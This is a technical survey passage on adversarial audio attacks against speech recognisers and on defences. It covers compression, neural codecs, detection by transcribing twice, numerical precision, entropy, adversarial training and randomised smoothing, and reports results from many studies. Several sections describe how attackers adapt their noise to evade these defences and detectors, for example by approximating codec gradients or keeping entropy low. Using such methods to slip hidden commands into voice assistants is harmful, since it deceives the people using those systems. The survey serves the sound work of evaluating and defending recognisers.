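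The need for access to the model is a bigger obstacle, because audio crafted to make one recogniser output a chosen sentence rarely works on another that was trained independently. This obstacle is smaller when a product uses public components. Schönherr and colleagues partly reverse-engineered the software of an Amazon Echo in 2018 and concluded that it probably used Kaldi, a public speech recognition toolkit.

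Home devices also process sound before they transcribe it. Many combine several microphones to focus on one direction and then reduce noise. *Perceptual Based Adversarial Audio Attacks* predicts that these steps would severely weaken its attack. Its playback tests took place in a chamber without echoes, and in one arrangement the microphone was 15 centimetres from the loudspeakers.

*GhostPrefix* (Liu, Innuganti and Yan, 2026) avoids several of these limits by using a sound of about one second that an attacker plays before somebody speaks. The sound works with speech the attacker has never heard, and it can resemble a notification tone or a car horn, so it does not have to be inaudible. Liu and colleagues tested it on 13 open models, including CTC recognisers and models with attention decoders. When played through the air, it added a chosen opening to the transcript in 91.5% of cases on average,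 and replaced the whole transcript with a chosen one in 89.5%.

These success rates are far above Protopopov's 40%, though below the 100% that Yakura and Sakuma reached with versions they had picked after many test plays. The attack needs no precise timing within the speech. Liu and colleagues also showed that false text in the transcript could mislead voice assistants and note-taking software. However, success may vary widely among the 13 models included in the average. In the earlier tests on conformer recognisers, a sound placed before the speech never made the CTC version output exactly "thank you". The sound must also come at the start of the audio that the recogniser processes, so the device has to be listening already.

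All these attacks took place in research settings. Schönherr and colleagues mention a real case in which television advertisements triggered purchase commands on Amazon devices, but the advertisements contained ordinary speech that the devices recognized correctly. An attacker can also play ordinary speech when nobody is in the room, which requires neither access to the model nor hours of computation. Adversarial noise is worth the extra effort mainly when people are present and the attacker needs to keep them from understanding the command.

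## Which defences work?

An attacker who has a recogniser's weights and knows its defence can usually still make it fail. The better defences force that attacker to use much louder noise, or work well against attackers who know less. Many published results look stronger because the researchers designed the noise for an undefended recogniser and then added the defence. An adaptive evaluation is a harder test, in which the attacker designs the noise with the defence in place.

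Das and Chau's defence, dropping the CTC head at inference, works only for recognisers that have a second output. Other defences alter the audio before transcription, try to detect signs of an attack, or change how the recogniser is trained.

### Compressing the audio

MP3 compression discards sounds that louder sounds mask. Some attackers use masking to hide their noise, so compressing a recording before transcription might remove the noise and keep the speech.

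Andronic, Kürzinger and colleagues (2020), in *MP3 Compression To Diminish Adversarial Noise in End-to-End Speech Recognition*, tested MP3 compression as a defence on a recogniser with a CTC head and an attention decoder. They generated the adversarial noise in a single step, without accounting for the compression. The character error rate was 17.8% on the original recordings, 62.2% on the attacked ones and 57.4% after strong MP3 compression, so compression removed only about a tenth of the error the attack had added. In most of the attacked recordings the noise had more energy than the speech, which makes the result weak evidence about quieter attacks.

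Compression also made recognition of ordinary noisy speech less accurate, raising the character error rate from 19.1% to 29.1% with white noise at an SNR of 30 dB. Training on compressed speech avoids much of this loss of accuracy. A recogniser that Andronic and colleagues trained and tested on MP3 files had an error rate of 20.2% without an attack, but it was hardly more resistant to attacks.

An attacker who knows about the compression can include it in the optimisation. Write $g$ for the compression and $f$ for the recogniser. The targeted attack becomes

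$$\min_\delta \; \|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot L\big(f(g(x+\delta)),\, y^*\big)$$

At each step, the attacker's software compresses the altered recording, transcribes the result and works out how to change the audio. For MP3, the attacker can use Carlini and Wagner's shortcut and compute the gradient as if compression left the audio unchanged.

This often works because any usable transformation has to let speech through, and the attacker can build the false words from whatever kinds of sound survive. Doing so usually takes louder noise. *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition* tested MP3 compression as a defence for DeepSpeech 2. Targeted attacks still succeeded, but their SNR fell from 27 dB on the undefended recogniser to 16 dB, which is about 13 times as much noise energy and makes the attack easier to hear. The defence raised the WER on unaltered speech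 only from 8% to 9%.

### Neural codecs and a misleading attack

Neural audio codecs are trained networks that compress sound. An encoder turns the audio into vectors, and the codec replaces each vector with entries from learned lists. The entry from the first list roughly matches the vector, and the entry from each later list approximates the remaining difference.

For example, suppose the first list contains 0, 5 and 10, and the second contains −2, 0 and 2. The codec stores 7.3 as 5 plus 2, which makes 7. If an attacker raises the number to 7.4, the codec still stores 7, which erases the perturbation. More lists would reproduce the speech more accurately, but they would also preserve more of the noise.

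Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan (2026), in *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR*, tried three such codecs, EnCodec, DAC and Mimi. They first used untargeted noise that ignored the codec and had a peak of at most a thousandth of the speech's. These are the word error rates:

| Compression | Whisper base | wav2vec 2.0 base, CTC |
|---|---|---|
| None, no attack | 5.25% | 3.94% |
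| None, attack | 38.46% | 10.06% |
| MP3, attack | 19.59% | 17.51% |
| Opus, attack | 19.22% | 16.66% |
| EnCodec, attack | 10.53% | 5.67% |
| DAC, attack | 11.07% | 6.28% |
| Mimi, attack | 8.94% | 5.17% |

The neural codecs removed most of the damage. MP3 and the internet audio format Opus halved Whisper's error rate, but they raised the CTC recogniser's error rate above its level under the attack alone. This was presumably because such strong compression distorted the speech.

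Prescott and colleagues then gave the attacker full knowledge of the codec and allowed noise with a peak five times as high. The attack, which used the same shortcut as for MP3, produced a WER of only about 7% on Whisper with each neural codec, lower than in the table despite these advantages. Since an informed attacker can always ignore the codec when creating the noise, the low WER suggests a weak attack rather than a strong defence.

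The shortcut is a poor guide to a codec. It predicts that raising 7.3 to 7.4 will raise the output by 0.1, when the output stays at 7. Prescott and colleagues therefore designed a second attack that replaces the choice of the nearest entry with a weighted average. For a remainder $r$ and list entries $e_j$, the weights are

$$w_j = \frac{e^{-\|r-e_j\|^2/\tau}}{\sum_i e^{-\|r-e_i\|^2/\tau}}$$

Suppose the remainder is 0.9 and the only entries are 0 and 2. The real codec picks 0 until the remainder passes 1, so a small change has no effect. With $\tau = 1$, the weighted average is about 0.80 and rises smoothly with the remainder, so the attacker can tell which way to adjust the audio. The attacker gradually shrinks $\tau$ during the attack, which brings the average closer to the codec's real choice.

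This attack raised error rates substantially, especially when the codec used few lists or a moderate number. Codecs with a moderate number had often seemed best against noise designed without the codec in mind, and they lost most of that advantage. Prescott and colleagues did not tune the new attack for each codec, so a stronger one may exist.

Software that tries to clean up the recording also makes ordinary speech harder to recognise. Nafez and colleagues fine-tuned Whisper medium for Portuguese and attacked it with noise generated using the public version. Without a defence, the fine-tuned model had a WER of 12.5% on ordinary speech and 83.6% under attack. A standard speech denoiser changed these to 14.2% and 62.5%. A diffusion model, which regenerates the recording to resemble clean speech, changed them to 29.4% and 54.4%. The attacker took neither defence into account.

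### Transcribing the recording twice

A detector only has to raise an alarm, so it can use a transformation that would spoil the final transcript. Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues (2021), in *WaveGuard*, transcribe both the original recording $x$ and a transformed copy $g(x)$. Their software flags the recording if the two transcripts differ by more than a threshold $t$:

$$\text{CER}\big(f(x),\, f(g(x))\big) > t$$

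This defence transcribes the audio before and after a transformation and measures the difference in characters, divided by the length of the longer transcript. Ordinary speech should produce nearly the same text both times. For an adversarial example, the first transcript might be "please call my sister now" and the second "we ate dinner at home", because the transformation has disturbed the adversarial noise.

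Hussain and colleagues tried five transformations and report that most could separate ordinary recordings from attacked ones when the attacker did not account for the detector. Two also worked against an attacker who knew every detail of the defence. One, linear predictive coding, describes the speech with a small set of filter settings and rebuilds it from them. The other converts the sound to a frequency summary and back. Simple compression and filtering were easier to bypass.

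The experience with neural codecs is a reason to be cautious about the two successes. An informed attack can fail because the defence is strong or because the gradient through a complicated reconstruction is poor. Stronger attacks on the same transformations would help show which explanation is right.

A stronger attack can still succeed against a defence it was not designed to evade. When Liao and colleagues processed audio with WaveGuard before passing it to Whisper-small, the model's WER on unaltered speech rose from 4.75% to 6.76%. WaveGuard reduced the WER from 61.1% to 15.5% for noise made with projected gradient descent, but only from 78.8% to 55.4% for noise made with a method designed to transfer between models.

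### Transcribing only part of the recording

The temporal-dependency test, which Zhuolin Yang and colleagues proposed in 2019, checks a recording without transforming it. As Hussain and colleagues describe it, the software transcribes the beginning of the recording separately and compares the result with the matching part of the full transcript. If the recogniser transcribes the whole clip as "please call my sister now" but the first half as "we ate", the recording is suspicious.

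The test assumes that the noise works only when the recording is whole. An encoder uses sound from many frames, so cutting the recording changes the probabilities even in the part that remains. But an attacker can optimise the noise so that shorter clips also produce the right text. A later attack did this by including several possible cutting points in the CTC loss. Hussain and colleagues report that it fooled the detector every time with very little extra noise.

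### Changing the numerical precision

Changing the format in which a neural network stores its numbers can undo an attack that barely succeeds. Formats differ in precision. Near the value 1, BF16 numbers are about 0.008 apart, while FP16 numbers are about 0.001 apart. Switching between them slightly shifts many of the network's calculations, which rarely matters for ordinary speech.

*Precision-Varying Prediction (PVP)* uses this effect both to resist attacks and to detect them. To resist them, the recogniser picks one of three formats at random for each recording. With a CTC recogniser built on wav2vec 2.0, this left the WER on clean LibriSpeech recordings at 2.04%. Carlini and Wagner's attack, made for one format, had produced its target transcript exactly every time, but with random formats, 39% of transcripts differed from the target.

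The attack still succeeded completely on 61% of recordings. The WER against the attacker's target rose only from 0% to 10.93%, so many of the other transcripts probably contained most of the false sentence. The figures do not measure how often the recogniser recovered the speaker's real words. Combining the outputs from several formats also did little against untargeted noise in some of Liao and colleagues' tests, lowering one attack's WER only from 77.7% to 76.1%.

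To detect attacks, the method runs the recogniser in all three formats and measures how much the transcripts disagree. *Precision-Varying Prediction (PVP)* compared this detector with the temporal-dependency test, Noise Flooding and DistriBlock. Noise Flooding measures how much random noise it takes to change the transcript. DistriBlock uses the mean entropy of the recogniser's output probabilities.

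The comparison uses a measure called AUROC. Pick one attacked and one ordinary recording at random. AUROC is the probability that the detector gives the attacked one the higher score, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The attacker knew nothing of the detectors, and the ranges cover versions of each recogniser trained in different formats:

| Recogniser | Disagreement between formats | Noise Flooding | Temporal dependency | Mean entropy |
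|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTC | 0.91–0.95 | 0.87–0.89 | 0.93–0.94 | 0.99 |
| Recurrent attention | 0.91–0.98 | 0.70–0.73 | 0.81–0.83 | 0.96–0.97 |
| Transformer attention | 0.75–0.78 | 0.89–0.91 | 0.85–0.91 | 0.97 |
| Whisper | 0.77–0.86 | 0.85–0.91 | 0.91–0.96 | 0.94–0.99 |

Entropy was the best signal in most cases, but it requires access to the output probabilities, while the other three need only transcripts. The temporal-dependency test did not work on recordings of one or two words, so the comparison left them out. This is a serious gap for voice assistants, because many commands are short.

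### Does peaky CTC output hide an attack?

In most frames, a CTC network gives nearly all the probability to the blank, which might make mean entropy a poor way to detect attacks. Suppose a five-second recording has 250 frames, each with an entropy of 0.02. An attack that leaves one frame with probabilities of 0.46, 0.44 and 0.10 raises that frame's entropy to 0.95, but raises the average only from 0.020 to 0.024. If the attack leaves twenty such frames, the average rises to 0.094, almost five times its normal level.

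Peaky output can therefore hide a change to a single word, but it also keeps normal entropy so low that widespread uncertainty stands out. With an AUROC of 0.99 for CTC, entropy detected whole false sentences very well, at least when the attacker ignored it. These experiments did not compare a peaky CTC network with a smoother one, so we cannot tell from them whether peakiness helped or hindered detection.

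An attacker who knows about the alarm can look for noise that produces a false transcript with low entropy. *Precision-Varying Prediction (PVP)* tested such attacks on three versions of a German CTC recogniser. It measured the noise by segmental signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), which averages the ratio over short stretches of the recording. Before the attacker adapted, the segmental SNR was about 19 to 20 dB.

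| Detector | AUROC, attacker unaware | AUROC, attacker aware | Segmental SNR, attacker aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement between formats | 0.86–0.94 | 0.47–0.48 | 17.4 to 18.8 dB |
| Mean entropy | 0.95–0.96 | 0.68–0.70 | 14.5 to 15.3 dB |
| Both scores | 0.98–0.99 | 0.63–0.64 | 8.4 to 10.1 dB |
| Entropy in all three formats | 0.95–0.96 | 0.47–0.53 | −0.5 to 3.6 dB |

Every adaptive attack produced its target sentence exactly. Disagreement between formats no longer helped detect the attacks, while entropy still helped somewhat. Combining the signals mainly made the attack louder. At −0.5 dB, the noise was about as strong as the speech, so anyone listening would notice it. Louder noise is less of an obstacle if a computer processes uploaded files and no one listens to them.

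CTC training might make an entropy alarm easier to evade, since it pushes a network towards confident predictions in almost every frame. This is an inference, because the adaptive tests included no attention decoders for comparison.

The same concern applies to recognisers that accept confident CTC drafts, such as IBM's Granite Speech with its entropy threshold. Saon and colleagues tested the threshold for accuracy and speed, not as a defence. It might still stop many existing attacks, since one uncertain frame is enough to send the draft to the language model. But an attacker who kept every frame's entropy below the threshold could, in principle, get a false transcript accepted without the language model checking it. Testing this would require an attack that penalises the highest entropy in any frame rather than the average.

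### Training on attacked recordings

Adversarial training shows the recogniser attacked recordings together with their correct transcripts. In its standard form, it looks for the weights $\theta$ that keep the loss low even under the worst noise within a limit:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)\Big]$$

Each training step therefore includes an attack. In practice the attack is short, because a search as long as Carlini and Wagner's would make training too slow.

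*Audio Adversarial Examples for Robust Hybrid CTC/Attention Speech Recognition* used recorded TED talks and single-step noise to train a recogniser with a CTC head and an attention decoder. It added attacked copies only in the second half of training, to 5% of the batches. One version was trained on noise computed from the attention loss, and another on noise computed from the attention and CTC losses combined. The test noise was computed from the attention loss.

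| Training | CTC weight in decoding | WER, no attack | WER, attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0 | 22.8% | 89.1% |
| Ordinary | 0.5 | 18.6% | 89.9% |
| With attention noise | 0 | 19.6% | 63.3% |
| With attention noise | 0.5 | 16.9% | 56.8% |
| With combined noise | 0 | 19.8% | 65.0% |
| With combined noise | 0.5 | 16.5% | 58.6% |

After adversarial training, giving CTC half the weight in decoding reduced the word error rate under attack by more than six points, though the same change had made no useful difference to the ordinary recogniser. The CTC head may have helped because the test noise did not target it directly. Adding a language model to decoding slightly increased the errors under attack for all three recognisers.

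The drop in errors on unaltered speech is unusual for adversarial training, and other differences between the recognisers may explain some of it. The ordinary recogniser had about 50 million weights, while the adversarially trained ones had 14 million. The paper describes the attacked recordings as a single test set and doesn't specify which recogniser's gradients produced them. If they came from the ordinary recogniser, noise made for each adversarially trained one would probably have caused more errors.

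Liao and colleagues' results show that adversarial training can look effective when the attacker doesn't account for it. They trained Whisper-small on attacked speech, which raised its WER on ordinary recordings from 4.75% to 5.72%. When they tested the trained model on noise made using the undefended one, its WER was only 8.7% for noise made with projected gradient descent, but 30.3% for noise made with the method designed for transfer.

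### Training against a likely attacker

In a much larger study, Nafez and colleagues tried to protect private recognisers fine-tuned from public ones. Standard adversarial training reduced the average word error rate from 92.6% to 42.8% on speech with noise generated using the public model, but raised it from 16.4% to 20.3% on ordinary speech.

Their own method, TransferBreaker, concentrates on the noise that such an attacker is likely to use. Half of the attacked training recordings contain noise made on the public model. The other half contain noise that combines gradients from the public model and the private one. Training minimises

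$$L\big(f_t(x), y\big) + 4\,L\big(f_t(x+\delta), y\big) + 2.5 \cdot \frac{1}{d}\,\big\|h_t(x+\delta) - h_b(x)\big\|_2^2$$

Here $f_t$ is the private recogniser and $h_t$ its encoder, $h_b$ is the public encoder, and $d$ is the number of values in the encoder's output. The last term keeps the private encoder's vectors for an attacked recording close to the public encoder's vectors for the original. The loss $L$ is CTC loss for CTC recognisers and cross-entropy for Whisper.

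TransferBreaker lowered the average WER under noise from the public model to 27.8%, with 18.9% on ordinary speech. The protection weakened as the attacker learned more:

| What the attacker has | wav2vec 2.0, Polish | Whisper medium, Polish | wav2vec 2.0, Portuguese | Whisper medium, Portuguese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 16.8% | 12.0% | 23.9% | 15.1% |
| The public model | 24.8% | 24.2% | 32.7% | 21.7% |
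| Also the training method | 40.7% | 44.1% | 48.9% | 44.7% |
| Also the training data | 45.2% | 48.6% | 53.4% | 49.1% |
| The private weights | 54.5% | 57.5% | 61.0% | 58.3% |

In the third and fourth rows, the attacker uses TransferBreaker to train a copy of the private recogniser, then uses the copy to make the noise. Even when the copy was trained on the same data and differed only in its random seed, the attack was eight or nine points weaker than one made with the real weights. Secrecy therefore offers some protection, but much less than when the attacker has only the public model and knows nothing about the defence.

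An attacker who had the private weights did about as well against TransferBreaker as against standard adversarial training. The attack caused errors in more than half of the transcribed words, though the noise was still quiet, at an SNR of at least 27 dB.

TransferBreaker's extra protection takes a lot of computation during training. With wav2vec 2.0 and 30 hours of Polish, one pass through the data took 0.14 hours for ordinary fine-tuning, 1 hour for standard adversarial training and 1.8 hours for TransferBreaker. The method adds no computation once the recogniser is in use. Nafez and colleagues did not test targeted attacks, although a recogniser that kept the correct transcript under all noise would resist those too.

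This training prepares a recogniser for noise added to the waveform. In June 2026, Liao and colleagues perturbed speech features instead, and defences built for waveform noise are less suited to such changes.

### Adding noise and voting

Randomised smoothing, a method developed for image classifiers, protects a recogniser by adding random noise to its input. For an image, the software makes many copies, adds different noise to each, classifies them, and returns the most common label. If this noise is much stronger than the attacker's perturbation, the classifier can barely distinguish noisy copies of the altered image from noisy copies of the original.

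Voting across noisy copies of an input works well when there are ten possible labels, but speech has far more possible transcripts. A recogniser that gets each word right 80% of the time, independently of the others, will get a whole 20-word sentence right only about 1% of the time. In *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition*, Olivier and Raj found that 100 noisy copies of a recording typically produced 100 different transcripts, so no transcript could win the vote.

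They voted on words instead, using ROVER, a program that US standards researchers introduced in 1997 to combine different recognisers. ROVER lines up the transcripts and picks the most common word at each position. If three noisy copies produce "we hate dinner at home", "we ate diner at home" and "we ate dinner at rome", the vote gives "we ate dinner at home", even though each copy has one word wrong. In the 20-word example, a vote over 16 copies would get each word right more than 99% of the time if errors were independent. Real errors are less independent, so the gain is smaller.

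ROVER also needs the approximate time of each word. A CTC head provides these times through the spikes in its letter probabilities, while the attention recogniser in the study gave less precise times.

Random noise strong enough to be useful made DeepSpeech 2 much less accurate. With the stronger of two noise levels, roughly 7 to 11 dB below the speech, Olivier and Raj obtained these results on unattacked LibriSpeech recordings:

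| Method | WER |
|---|---|
| No random noise | 9.7% |
| Random noise, one transcript | 63% |
| Most common of 100 transcripts | 69% |
| Word vote over 16 transcripts | 50% |
| Trained on noisy speech, one transcript | 16% |
| Trained on noisy speech, word vote over 16 | 12% |

Training on noisy speech restored most of the accuracy, and voting on the words with ROVER improved it further. Using more than about 50 copies was impractical because ROVER's running time grew faster than the number of transcripts.

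Olivier and Raj then attacked the first 100 test recordings. Their attacker knew the defence and averaged the gradient over 16 draws of the random noise at each step. Without this averaging, the random noise would have made the gradients less reliable and the defence would have looked stronger. The untargeted attacks had a fixed SNR, while the targeted attack could use as much noise as it needed:

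| Defence | WER, no attack | WER, untargeted at 30 dB | WER, untargeted at 25 dB | SNR of targeted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 89% | 100% | 27 dB |
| MP3 compression | 9% | 71% | 79% | 16 dB |
| Noise training and random noise, no vote | 19% | 46% | 64% | 8 dB |
| Noise training, random noise and word vote | 14% | 46% | 60% | 8 dB |

The vote made the recogniser more accurate on ordinary speech but hardly more resistant to attack. Most of the resistance came from adding random noise and training the recogniser to handle it.

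The targeted attack still worked against the full defence, with a WER of 6% against the attacker's sentence, but it needed about 80 times as much noise energy as before. Olivier and Raj say that noise is usually hard to hear at an SNR above about 20 to 25 dB, so their defence made quiet targeted attacks fail. However, untargeted attacks with noise at 30 dB still raised the WER from 14% to 46%, which does not support their description of the defence as robust to all attacks that use inaudible noise.

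### What smoothing can guarantee

Smoothing has one advantage that the other defences lack, which is a mathematical guarantee. Choose a sentence $s$ and an acceptable WER $k$, say 20%. Let $p$ be the probability that a transcript made with random noise has a WER below $k$ against $s$. If $p$ is more than one half, Olivier and Raj prove that the probability stays above one half for any perturbation with

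$$\|\delta\|_2 < R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \Phi^{-1}(1-p)\right) = \sigma\, \Phi^{-1}(p)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the random noise, and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. The guarantee is about closeness to $s$, which is normally the recogniser's own output. If that output was wrong before the attack, the guarantee applies to closeness to the wrong sentence.

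The guarantee also covers only extremely quiet perturbations. If $p$ is 0.9, the perturbation's total size over the whole waveform can be at most $R$ = 1.28σ. A five-second recording has 80,000 samples, so the random noise has a total size of about $\sigma\sqrt{80{,}000}$, or 283σ, and the perturbation must be at least about 47 dB quieter than the noise. If the speech is 9 dB louder than the random noise, it must be at least about 56 dB louder than the perturbation. In the targeted attack on the undefended recogniser, the difference was 27 dB, so the perturbation had about 800 times the energy that the guarantee allows. Raising $p$ to 0.999 would reduce the required difference only to about 48 dB.

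Estimating $p$ with enough confidence takes tens of thousands of transcriptions of each recording. Olivier and Raj, who used 16 for voting, considered that many infeasible for a large recogniser and did not certify any recordings.
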